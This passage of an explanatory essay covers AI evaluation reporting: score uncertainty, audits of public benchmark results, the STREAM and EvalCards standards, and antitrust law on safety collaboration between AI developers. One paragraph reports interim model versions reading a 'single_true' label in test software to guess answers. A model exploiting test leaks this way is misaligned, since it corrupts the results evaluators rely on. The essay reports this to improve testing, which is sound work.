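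Companies can learn more from a short test by sharing which items each model solved. Suppose the models that scored 40% and 55% took the same 100 items. Both solved 35 of them, the first alone solved 5, and the second alone solved 20. Only the 25 items on which they differ carry information about the gap, and the interval narrows to about 6 to 24 points. The companies would only need to share a list of passes and failures by item number, not their models' answers, and an outside body could hold the questions.

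All these intervals assume that the items are independent. If ten questions on a test cover the same laboratory procedure, a model that gets the procedure wrong may fail all ten, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula indicates. The formula also accounts only for chance, not for differences in harness or grading, so a narrow interval around a badly matched comparison gives false confidence.

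Allowing repeated attempts can change a score by far more than random variation does. A model that solves each item with probability 0.2 averages 20% with one attempt per item. With five independent attempts, where any success counts, it fails an item only if all five attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so its average score rises to about 67%.

Readers can't use this sum to convert one company's five-attempt score into a single-attempt score. A second model that always solves the same 20 items out of 100 and never solves the others would score 20% whether it had one attempt or five. Most models lie somewhere between these extremes, so a single-attempt score of 20% is compatible with any five-attempt score from 20% to 67%. Readers would need the record of individual attempts to make the conversion.

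For safeguards, the number of attempts is often the most important condition, because attackers can try again. A filter that fails on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Firms also need to report the number of runs behind a score of zero. If a model never misbehaves in 30 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be almost 10%. With 300 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

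### What an audit of public results found

Besides its reporting format, *Evaluation Cards* contains an audit of how organisations report AI test results. Its software collected 101,955 public results from Every Eval Ever, a community repository. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software added descriptions of the benchmarks and models from other catalogues, then matched the different names that sources use for the same model or test, and checked each entry for missing information and conflicting scores.

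| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that lack at least one basic field needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Results that only one party reported | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores that diverge by more than the 5% threshold, among pairs with several reporting parties | 7.2% | About 900 pairs |
| Scores that diverge by more than the 5% threshold, among metrics with several reporting organisations | 51.9% | 181 groups of results |

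For most tests, the basic fields are just the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of those answers. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and maximum length from 95.6%. Tests of agents should also include an evaluation plan and its limits, but no entry had either. The audit therefore supports the claim that readers usually can't repeat a published test, let alone adjust for its conditions.

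Its evidence on conflicting scores is thinner. The 51.9% figure comes from only 94 groups out of 181, and the 7.2% figure comes from the same audit with a broader denominator. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 items, two identical runs will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Some of the divergence the audit found must be noise, which the audit doesn't separate from differences in method. The 98.2% figure may matter more, because almost no result has a second score that could reveal a problem.

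For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may exist because much of the repository's content comes from testing software that can log settings automatically, whereas scores copied from company announcements come without logs.

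This also limits what the audit can show about safety tests. Automated extraction can establish only that a detail is missing from the sources it reads. The developer may still have recorded the detail without publishing it, or published it in a part of a model report that the software never processed. Extraction also can't find results that a company keeps private.

The fields also suit safety testing poorly. For a test like the VCT, a reader needs to know whether the safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. An entry could include both temperature and answer length without either of these. The audit did find that developers were the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This is encouraging, but a public safety benchmark that anyone can run on a released model is very different from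 a confidential bioweapons test on an unreleased one. Reed and colleagues' close reading of three model reports covers far fewer results, but it is better evidence about the tests that matter most for safety.

### Would full disclosure be enough?

If missing information is the problem, companies might solve it by publishing everything about their tests while continuing to test in their own ways. Reporting standards such as STREAM take this approach. It appeals to companies because they could keep the methods they have spent years developing.

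Disclosure completely solves part of the problem. If two companies publish the outcome of every attempt on every shared test item, a reader can apply one scoring rule to both, count only first attempts, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. If they also publish the answers, someone can regrade both sets with the same grader. The companies don't need to agree on any of this beforehand.

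But even complete details of one test don't show how a model would have done in another. A reader with a full record of GPT-6.2 Astra's run with the adapter, including every action it took, still couldn't work out that the model scores 70.3% on the Standard harness. To find that out, someone has to run the model again. ARC Prize could do so, but its 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels on each of the two harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total. If the model is unreleased or the test is confidential, outsiders can't repeat the run without the developer's help.

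Disclosure also helps only if readers notice what companies disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of the launch. But the opening summary of OpenAI's announcement mentions only the 99.9%, and ARC Prize's results table omits the labels given on its detailed page. Full disclosure would let a careful specialist avoid most bad comparisons, but a minister or a customer is more likely to see one number per model, so those numbers have to be comparable already.

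### Are identical set-ups fair?

OpenAI's complaint in July raises the opposite difficulty, that a common method may unfairly favour the models that happen to suit it. OpenAI argues that benchmarks never measure the model alone, and that a harness that discards a model's reasoning handicaps a model that does best when it remembers what it has done.

According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built. Both are worth measuring, but the adapter results should matter more to a customer who will use those features anyway. The adapter runs also cost less and were about 3.7 times as fast, so extra spending does not explain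 their results.

The case for adapting the set-up is even stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests are meant to show what a determined person could get out of a model, and such a person will use whatever tools work best. If a score of 80% on a hacking test triggered stricter safeguards, a model like GPT-6 Astra could score 63% on a uniform harness and pass as safe, even though anyone with the developer's ordinary memory features could bring its score close to 100%.

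However, leaving the set-up to the developer is much riskier in a safety test than in a contest like ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had a strong incentive to look for settings that raised its score in July. A company testing for bioweapons knowledge may have the opposite incentive, since a low score can spare it the cost and delay of extra safeguards. It could get a low score without cheating, by stopping its search for better prompts a little early, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model had reached its limit.

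A common standard can deal with both problems if it sets the rules of the test but not every prompt. Testers could run each model twice, once on a uniform harness and once with the best set-up they can find within a stated budget of time and money. The first result would support comparisons, and the second would show how much the uniform harness had missed. ARC Prize has committed to something similar by reporting both of its harnesses with clear labels. For a dangerous capability, the second test would be more credible if the people running it gained nothing from a low score.

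Even a well-funded search may miss the best set-up. OpenAI, which knows its own model best, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. In the same month, Zeng and colleagues, who had no part in building the model, reached 95.35% on the public games with a harness that made it write each game's rules as a program and test them. With the same weights, the model had scored 13.33% on those games using the official harness.

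## Writing an assessment report that can be set beside a competitor's

AI companies already print competitors' results next to their own. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally took its figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and ran the tests itself only in some cases. If a company doesn't publish the conditions of a test, competitors who reprint the result can't include them either.

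A company that follows a reporting standard can keep its own test and still give readers a reference point for the score. Suppose one model scores 50% on a test where virologists average 60%, and another scores 50% on a different test where similar virologists average 25%. The second result is more worrying, and readers can tell this without seeing any questions from either test.

Readers struggle to supply a baseline themselves when a report omits one. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on one test, the VCT, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had. Google could have avoided this mismatch by reporting its own baseline.

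### What STREAM requires

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, grew out of a checklist that one of them had used to analyse earlier test reports. The three lead authors expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

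| Group | Criteria | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability the test concerns, what scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the items, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
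| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and the techniques used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and under what conditions, or what replaces a human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term improvements, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

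A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when an AI model does.

Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For margins of error, the minimum is a labelled interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A grader gives 1 point for full credit, 0.5 for the minimum alone and 0 for anything less. The half points are meant to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. The list of failures is therefore more useful than the total, because a report could score well overall without stating whether the safeguards were on.

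Every assessment detail has to appear in the model report itself. If a benchmark's paper gives expert scores, the company gets no credit for them until it repeats them in its report. This saves a reader comparing two companies' reports from searching other papers for the right variant of each test.

Grading still takes judgement. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real reports with a draft of the standard, then clarified its wording. Even so, when Reed and colleagues applied the final version, they had two analysts score most tests independently. They settled disagreements in meetings and sometimes needed a majority vote.

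### Withholding a detail without losing the reader's trust

STREAM doesn't require companies to publish hazardous or proprietary details. A company can instead show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and meet the criterion by including that party's attestation in the report. This is especially useful for elicitation, because a competitor can learn that the company tested its model thoroughly without learning how.

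The arrangement is only as useful as the attestation. A sentence confirming that a company "shared details with" a government institute shows only that the company handed over documents. A useful attestation lists what the independent party saw, checked, and concluded, along with anything it requested but didn't receive. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest that the independent party verify that the company followed best practice and then confirm this publicly.

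It also helps if the outsider can publish without going through the company, because the company might quote only the flattering parts. SecureBio, which follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, has released reports on its pre-release tests separately from the developers whose models it assessed.

Sample questions don't need an attestation. A company can black out most of a question, including the name of a pathogen, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

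### A worked example

The following passage is invented, but many companies could write something like it:

> We gave our model a private 80-question test on troubleshooting laboratory work. It scored 52%, up from 47% for our previous model but still below expert level. We conclude that it would not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

Here is a rewrite, also invented, with a fictional outside evaluator called Northfield:

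> This test measures whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Our advisers consider such failures a major obstacle for someone with only an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known biological weapon. The test does not cover hands-on skill. We used all 80 questions, each with five possible answers. A typical question is: "A researcher stored [sample removed] overnight before [step removed], and the control failed too. Which of these changes would fix the problem?" The model chose [change removed], which is correct. We tested a version of the released model without refusal training or filters, and it refused no questions. It had web search, could run code, and gave one answer per question within ten minutes. We have withheld our prompts because they could help attackers. Northfield read them and 40 transcripts, and reported: "We tried six changes to the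 prompts. None raised the score by more than two points." Over five runs, the model averaged 52% (95% interval: 41% to 63%). Our previous model averaged 47% under the same conditions. Fifteen virologists with doctorates averaged 57% on the same test (95% interval: 51% to 63%). Before testing, we told Northfield that we would rule out expert-level skill only if the model's whole interval fell below the experts' average. It did not, so we are keeping our strictest biology safeguards.

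On eight of the STREAM criteria, the two versions would score roughly as follows:

| Criterion | First version | Reason | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and capability | 0.5 | Gives both, but not why the test suits the threat | 1 |
| Sample question and answer | 0 | None | 1 |
| Number of items | 1 | 80, the whole test | 1 |
| Safeguards during the test | 0 | No information | 1 |
| Elicitation | 0 | No information | 1, thanks to the attestation |
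| Margin of error and number of runs | 0 | Neither | 1 |
| Human scores | 0 | "Below expert level", with no figure | 1 |
| What would have changed the conclusion | 0 | No information | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | | **8** |

The rewrite also reaches a different conclusion. The first version treats the model as weaker than the experts, but 80 questions are too few to show that, and the five-point gain over the previous model could also be chance. The company might not have noticed either problem until it had to write down the intervals.

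A competitor learns the test's length, format and rough difficulty, and which tools the model had. It doesn't see the prompts or the other 79 questions, and the company can drop the sample question from later versions. The competitor can't rank its own model against this one, but it can see how hard the company looked for dangerous abilities and how cautiously the company interpreted the result.

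### Which details go to which audience

STREAM mainly covers public reporting. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* had proposed three audiences for the details of biological tests, based on discussions with experts and early thinking among the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Audience | Main details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, redacted sample tasks, headline findings, human scores, limitations |
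| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, chosen researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation |
| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Unfixed weaknesses in a particular model, training data, private test sets |

Many experts wanted companies to publish details of their elicitation, but the members and experts didn't agree enough to put it in the first tier. The brief suggests that companies might publish the number of hours they spent or general principles, such as the use of tools, and share the rest only within trusted networks. A company that follows this advice will usually need an attestation to earn full credit for elicitation under STREAM.

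The tiers depend mainly on how hazardous a detail is, so they don't always suit sharing between competitors. The second tier includes other developers, so it would show them a company's elicitation methods. The third tier has the opposite problem, since it keeps a specific weakness private until the developer fixes it or a set period passes, perhaps 12 months. The brief lets a company tell trusted networks that a model can be exploited, as long as it doesn't reveal the model or the method, but a competitor can't check its own model for the weakness without knowing the method.

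Results can also move a detail from one tier to another. Some of the experts argued for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is reasonable because a claim of safety needs more checking than an admission of danger, and details about a capable model are more useful to attackers. But readers would then have the least information about the models they worry about most, unless someone independent has seen the unpublished details.

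### A shorter format for ordinary comparisons

EvalCards, which Dhar and colleagues proposed in November 2025, is much shorter. A card lists the languages tested and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method. Separate parts cover safety results, outside risk assessments and any notes from the developer.

A customer would quickly spot missing information in the sample cards. The card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 without naming the metric, and the card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety results. But the cards have no dedicated fields for safeguards, margins of error or expert scores, so a government would learn little about a dangerous-capability test from even a complete card.

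Dhar and colleagues also want developers to give readers a way to challenge a claim, with a form, a named team and a timetable for responses. STREAM's criteria don't cover this, but it would be useful to a competitor that couldn't reproduce a result. *Evaluation Cards*, the separate project that audited public results, addresses comparisons more directly, with a question about how the choice of models and set-up could have affected a ranking.

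Formats like these would at least put information in predictable places. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

### Have companies adopted the standards?

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, although one could use the template without saying so. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) still cited STREAM for the finding that no model report met its criteria. The detailed scores come from Reed and colleagues' review of three 2025 reports, all written before STREAM existed.

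At least one of the three reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, but individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. All three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry probably did worse overall.

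Newer grades use other scales. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% for their documentation, while most providers scored below 60%. The score covers model documentation in general, and safety evaluation makes up a quarter of it. xAI's 80% therefore doesn't show that a reader could interpret one of its biology tests. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for information sharing.

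The biology chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that reporting has improved, though unevenly. For the VCT, OpenAI now uses the harder form that SecureBio recommends and gives the number of questions, 322. Beam's testers counted 279 in the full test, so readers can tell that the two companies didn't use exactly the same set. OpenAI also explains its 31% threshold, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Anthropic uses the experts' average of about 22%, so a 25% score would be notable at Anthropic but below OpenAI's threshold.

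OpenAI's treatment of refusals is especially helpful. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% threshold. But it had refused or only partly answered 16 of the questions for safety reasons, and when OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. A competitor that reported only the first figure could have reached the opposite conclusion about a similar model.

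The description of another test, TroubleshootingBench, would get mixed marks. OpenAI gives the number of questions (156), the qualifications of the people who wrote them, and the threshold, again set at the 80th percentile of experts. It describes the 12 people in the expert comparison only as independent experts with PhDs. The written description omits their fields, the time they had and the resources they could use, which STREAM's minimum also requires. It mentions one kind of error that the questions contain, poor homogenisation technique, but doesn't give a full sample question. OpenAI could add the missing details in a short paragraph.

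STREAM doesn't seem to have grown beyond chemical and biological benchmarks either, though McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. Other groups have written separate guidance for some of the gaps. Three sets of rules require companies to report on their use of their own models, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for those reports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that compare people working with and without AI, on which STREAM gives only preliminary advice. That gap matters more as question-and-answer tests become too easy for models. OpenAI considers two of its four tests of practical biology skills close to saturation, and acknowledges that further laboratory trials with people might change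 its conclusion about Astra.

### Good reports of bad tests, and other objections

McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a company can meet every criterion with a poor test. Even in a complete report, readers can find only the flaws that show up in the reported facts.

OpenAI found a flaw in one of its tests that no description of the questions, graders or scores would have revealed. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being given the number that do. The answer was always one. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it saw that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test and has published the flaw, so competitors can check their own software for similar leaks. A reporting standard gives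 companies a place to disclose such flaws, but only someone with access to the transcripts can find them.

Companies might also fill in a checklist for show. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make this difficult by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a company that never checked its automated grader against human graders can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why, and so can one that never tried alternative test conditions. Careful readers will notice that the work was skipped, but the total score will be the same as if the company had done it.

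The most practical objection to reporting all this detail is that it takes time just before a release, when safety teams have the least to spare. But much of the work is copying, since the paper that introduced a benchmark often gives the number of questions and the expert scores. The template is three pages long, and a company can describe its threat models and standard elicitation once for all its tests.

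A company can't add some items to the report after the test. For example, it has to recruit experts before it can report their scores, and it has to decide what result would change its mind before it sees any. A team that fills in the template while planning the test will spot these gaps in time, instead of having to leave them blank in the week of the launch.

A company that is short of time could add the less urgent details later in a dated update. OpenAI used this kind of update for a correction to the Astra report, which it published on September 3. On September 22 it corrected the model's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, and listed the change at the top of the report. The original report should still include the model version tested, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error, because competitors will start copying the score into their own tables on the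 day of the launch.

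## Keeping an exchange between competitors within antitrust law

A published model report raises few antitrust problems, since customers see it at the same time as competitors. Exchanging the same details privately is riskier, because companies that know one another's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. Talks between competitors therefore draw antitrust scrutiny.

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that state attorneys general and private parties can sue as well. Satisfying one agency therefore doesn't protect a company from suits by others. Private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their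 losses.

### What courts forbid and what they weigh

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and a good motive is no defence. Felstead gives the example of two AI companies that agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Even if they did so to pay for safety research, a court could treat the deal as ordinary price-fixing.

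Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of information usually gets this treatment, unless it is part of a deal on prices or output. In *Todd v. Exxon*, a 2001 case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court said an exchange is more suspect if the information is current or about the future, gives figures for individual companies rather than averages, or is hidden from customers. The danger is also greater in a market with few companies, because each can more easily predict what the others will do. There are few frontier developers, and they can't change that, so they have to be careful about what they exchange.

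The commercial value of information is a poor guide to the antitrust risk of sharing it. A competitor that learns a valuable elicitation method can build a better test or product, which increases competition. Sharing a launch date can reduce competition even though the date has no technical value, because a competitor that knows it has less reason to compete hard until then.

EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it through an exchange alone. The EU courts presume that a company that receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market uses them. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to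 clean better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks. By the same logic, AI companies could agree on how to measure safety, but they could not agree to do no more than the minimum.

### Three proposals

A company that finds a prompt that switches off its model's safeguards, and suspects that the prompt works on competitors' models too, can warn them at little legal risk. The warning contains technical information about a defect, helps customers, and leaves each recipient to decide what to do. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2014, declaring that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The exchange becomes riskier if the companies also discuss which customers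 have complained, or whether they should all postpone a launch until the flaw is fixed.

Suppose two companies tell each other how their unreleased models scored on a hacking test and when they plan to launch them. This information is about the future, specific to each company and hidden from customers. A company that learns its competitor's model is weaker and four months from release can delay its own launch or keep its prices up. Felstead lists projected release dates among the details that could soften competition in this way. Safety concerns might explain why the companies exchanged scores, but would rarely explain why they exchanged launch dates.

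The companies could reduce the risk by leaving out the dates or waiting until both models are on sale. Sharing only averages would not help much in such a small group. If two companies' scores average 60%, the one that scored 50% can work out that the other scored 70%. It is better for each company to send its scores to a government tester or another independent body, which can act on a dangerous result without passing it on to competitors.

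An agreement not to release any model until it passes a common test carries far more legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily condemn outright. A common-test agreement is milder, because a company holds back only its own failing model, but the companies would still have agreed on when they may release products.

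Courts might judge agreements between AI companies under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, as they sometimes do when an industry can't offer its product without shared restrictions. Sports leagues are the standard example, because teams can't play one another without common rules. The comparison is weak because AI companies already sell models without any such agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but no company's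 lawyer could rely on that.

The risk depends on how the companies design the arrangement. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This carries little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause.** This carries the most risk.
- **Each company signs separately with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
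- **A law requires the pause.** Companies that obey it don't break antitrust law.

Companies need firm commitments, checks and penalties before they will trust one another to pause, but a plaintiff could use all of these as evidence that an agreement exists.

Companies can keep much of the benefit of coordinating by agreeing only on the test. Each can then announce what it will do if its model fails, but it must make that decision independently. If four companies published identical pledges the day after a private meeting, a court might well infer that they had agreed on them.

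Antitrust law can also hinder coordination that a government would welcome. Just Security describes a recent executive order that asks developers to give the US government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow a longer review but fear falling behind competitors if they did so alone. Agreeing on a longer period together would raise the same legal problem as the common test.

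### Getting an answer in advance

Companies don't have to guess how the authorities would react. They have four main routes to more certainty, each with limits.

| Route | What a company gets | Main limits | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the Department currently intends to sue | The Department can decline to answer or change its mind later | Often months |
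| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC's view of the planned conduct | The FTC can withdraw it | Often months |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and damages limited to actual losses | The companies need a contract, and the Act excludes agreements that restrict sales | Time to negotiate the contract, then up to 30 days for official publication |
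| Work inside a standards organisation | The same protections for the organisation, if it also files a notification | The protections don't extend to the companies taking part | As long as it takes to agree on the standard |

A letter or opinion from one agency doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead noted in 2025 that AI companies had apparently not asked the Justice Department for a business review of their safety work. One possible reason is that the Department might decline to state its intentions, which would leave the companies more worried than before.

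Just Security argues that these procedures are too slow for urgent problems. This criticism is fair when a company has just found a flaw that attackers could soon use, but much weaker for a testing method that several companies will develop over a year. Companies could also ask for a review of a standing procedure for warnings well before they need to send one.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and testing, including the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably protect companies that design red-teaming methods together or exchange technical benchmarks. The Act excludes restrictions on sales, so it would not protect an agreement to withhold models that fail a test. It also excludes most exchanges about prices, costs and marketing. Just Security objects that formal contracts rarely suit fast-moving research, but companies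 that plan to share confidential test questions would want a contract anyway.

To benefit from the Act, a standards organisation must meet conditions that include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A closed group of four developers would not qualify. These conditions help prevent companies from using a standard to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, after steel companies had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. Any common body for AI assessments would need rules that stop large developers from writing a test that mainly suits their own models.

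Companies used to have a fifth source of help, the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued jointly in 2000. Under these, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration, even if courts might otherwise condemn that type of restriction outright. The guidelines also created "safety zones", including one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The leading AI companies would probably have fallen outside these zones, but their lawyers could still use the guidelines' general reasoning.

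The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, dissented, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several groups urged them to address AI safety. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. The antitrust experts on the panel surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance then.

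### The bill before Congress

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to settle part of the question. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI risk:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
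- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if their purpose is to reduce the same risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand.

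The bill's protected purposes include "evaluating" and "testing" a covered risk, so two companies could share a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They probably could not rely on the bill to share methods for a general test like ARC-AGI-3, because poor comparability isn't one of the six covered risks.

Under the bill, a company that claims protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange had another purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else. Companies could not use the bill as cover for price-fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their case or whose arrangement, though well-meant, was likely to increase the covered risks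 overall.

The safeguards on delays are weaker than they look. Companies have to give notice, but they don't have to wait for a reply, and the public can't see the notice. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, describes price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct as still illegal. But the bill's list of forbidden conduct refers only to the part on sharing information. The purpose test should still catch a delay that companies used to raise prices. It is less clear what would happen if companies sincerely agreed to a delay for safety reasons, but the delay also kept a smaller competitor out of the market.

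The purpose test could also leave cautious lawyers almost as nervous as they are now. Because elicitation methods can improve products too, a plaintiff could argue that the companies exchanged them partly for commercial gain, and the companies would then have to prove otherwise in court.

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity had not fully reassured companies, partly because it could not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed the Act 20 months later, exempting exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but it made the limits far clearer. The 2026 bill goes further, since the 2015 exemption covers sharing and assistance but not agreements to hold back products.

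Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers some safety research, while Just Security argues that the Act doesn't cover the new AI risks. Whether the Act applies may depend on what companies want to share. A trick that makes an AI agent break into a computer network looks like a conventional cyber threat, but the results of a virology test don't.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill (S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House). The House version went to the Judiciary Committee with nine sponsors, and FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, showed no further action on it as of late August. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. But the Chamber's panel was still debating in November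 whether AI companies should have an exemption at all.

### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of the bill argue that legal uncertainty discourages even exchanges that the law would allow. Felstead expects most safety collaborations to survive the rule of reason, but only after an expensive case that few companies would risk. People who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute report in Just Security that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration. The FMF has been cautious even in talks about how to detect the copying of models.

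This evidence shows that companies cite antitrust law, but not how much more they would share without it. A company that wants to keep its methods secret can use antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

The fear of private lawsuits is easier to document. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit claims this could harm paying subscribers. The filing shows that the companies face a risk that favorable guidance from a federal agency could not remove, though it doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

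Some critics of an antitrust exemption think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow more of this work than the debate suggests, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or quicker replies to requests for review. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that agencies would start weighing competition against other social goals, which they lack the authority and expertise to do.

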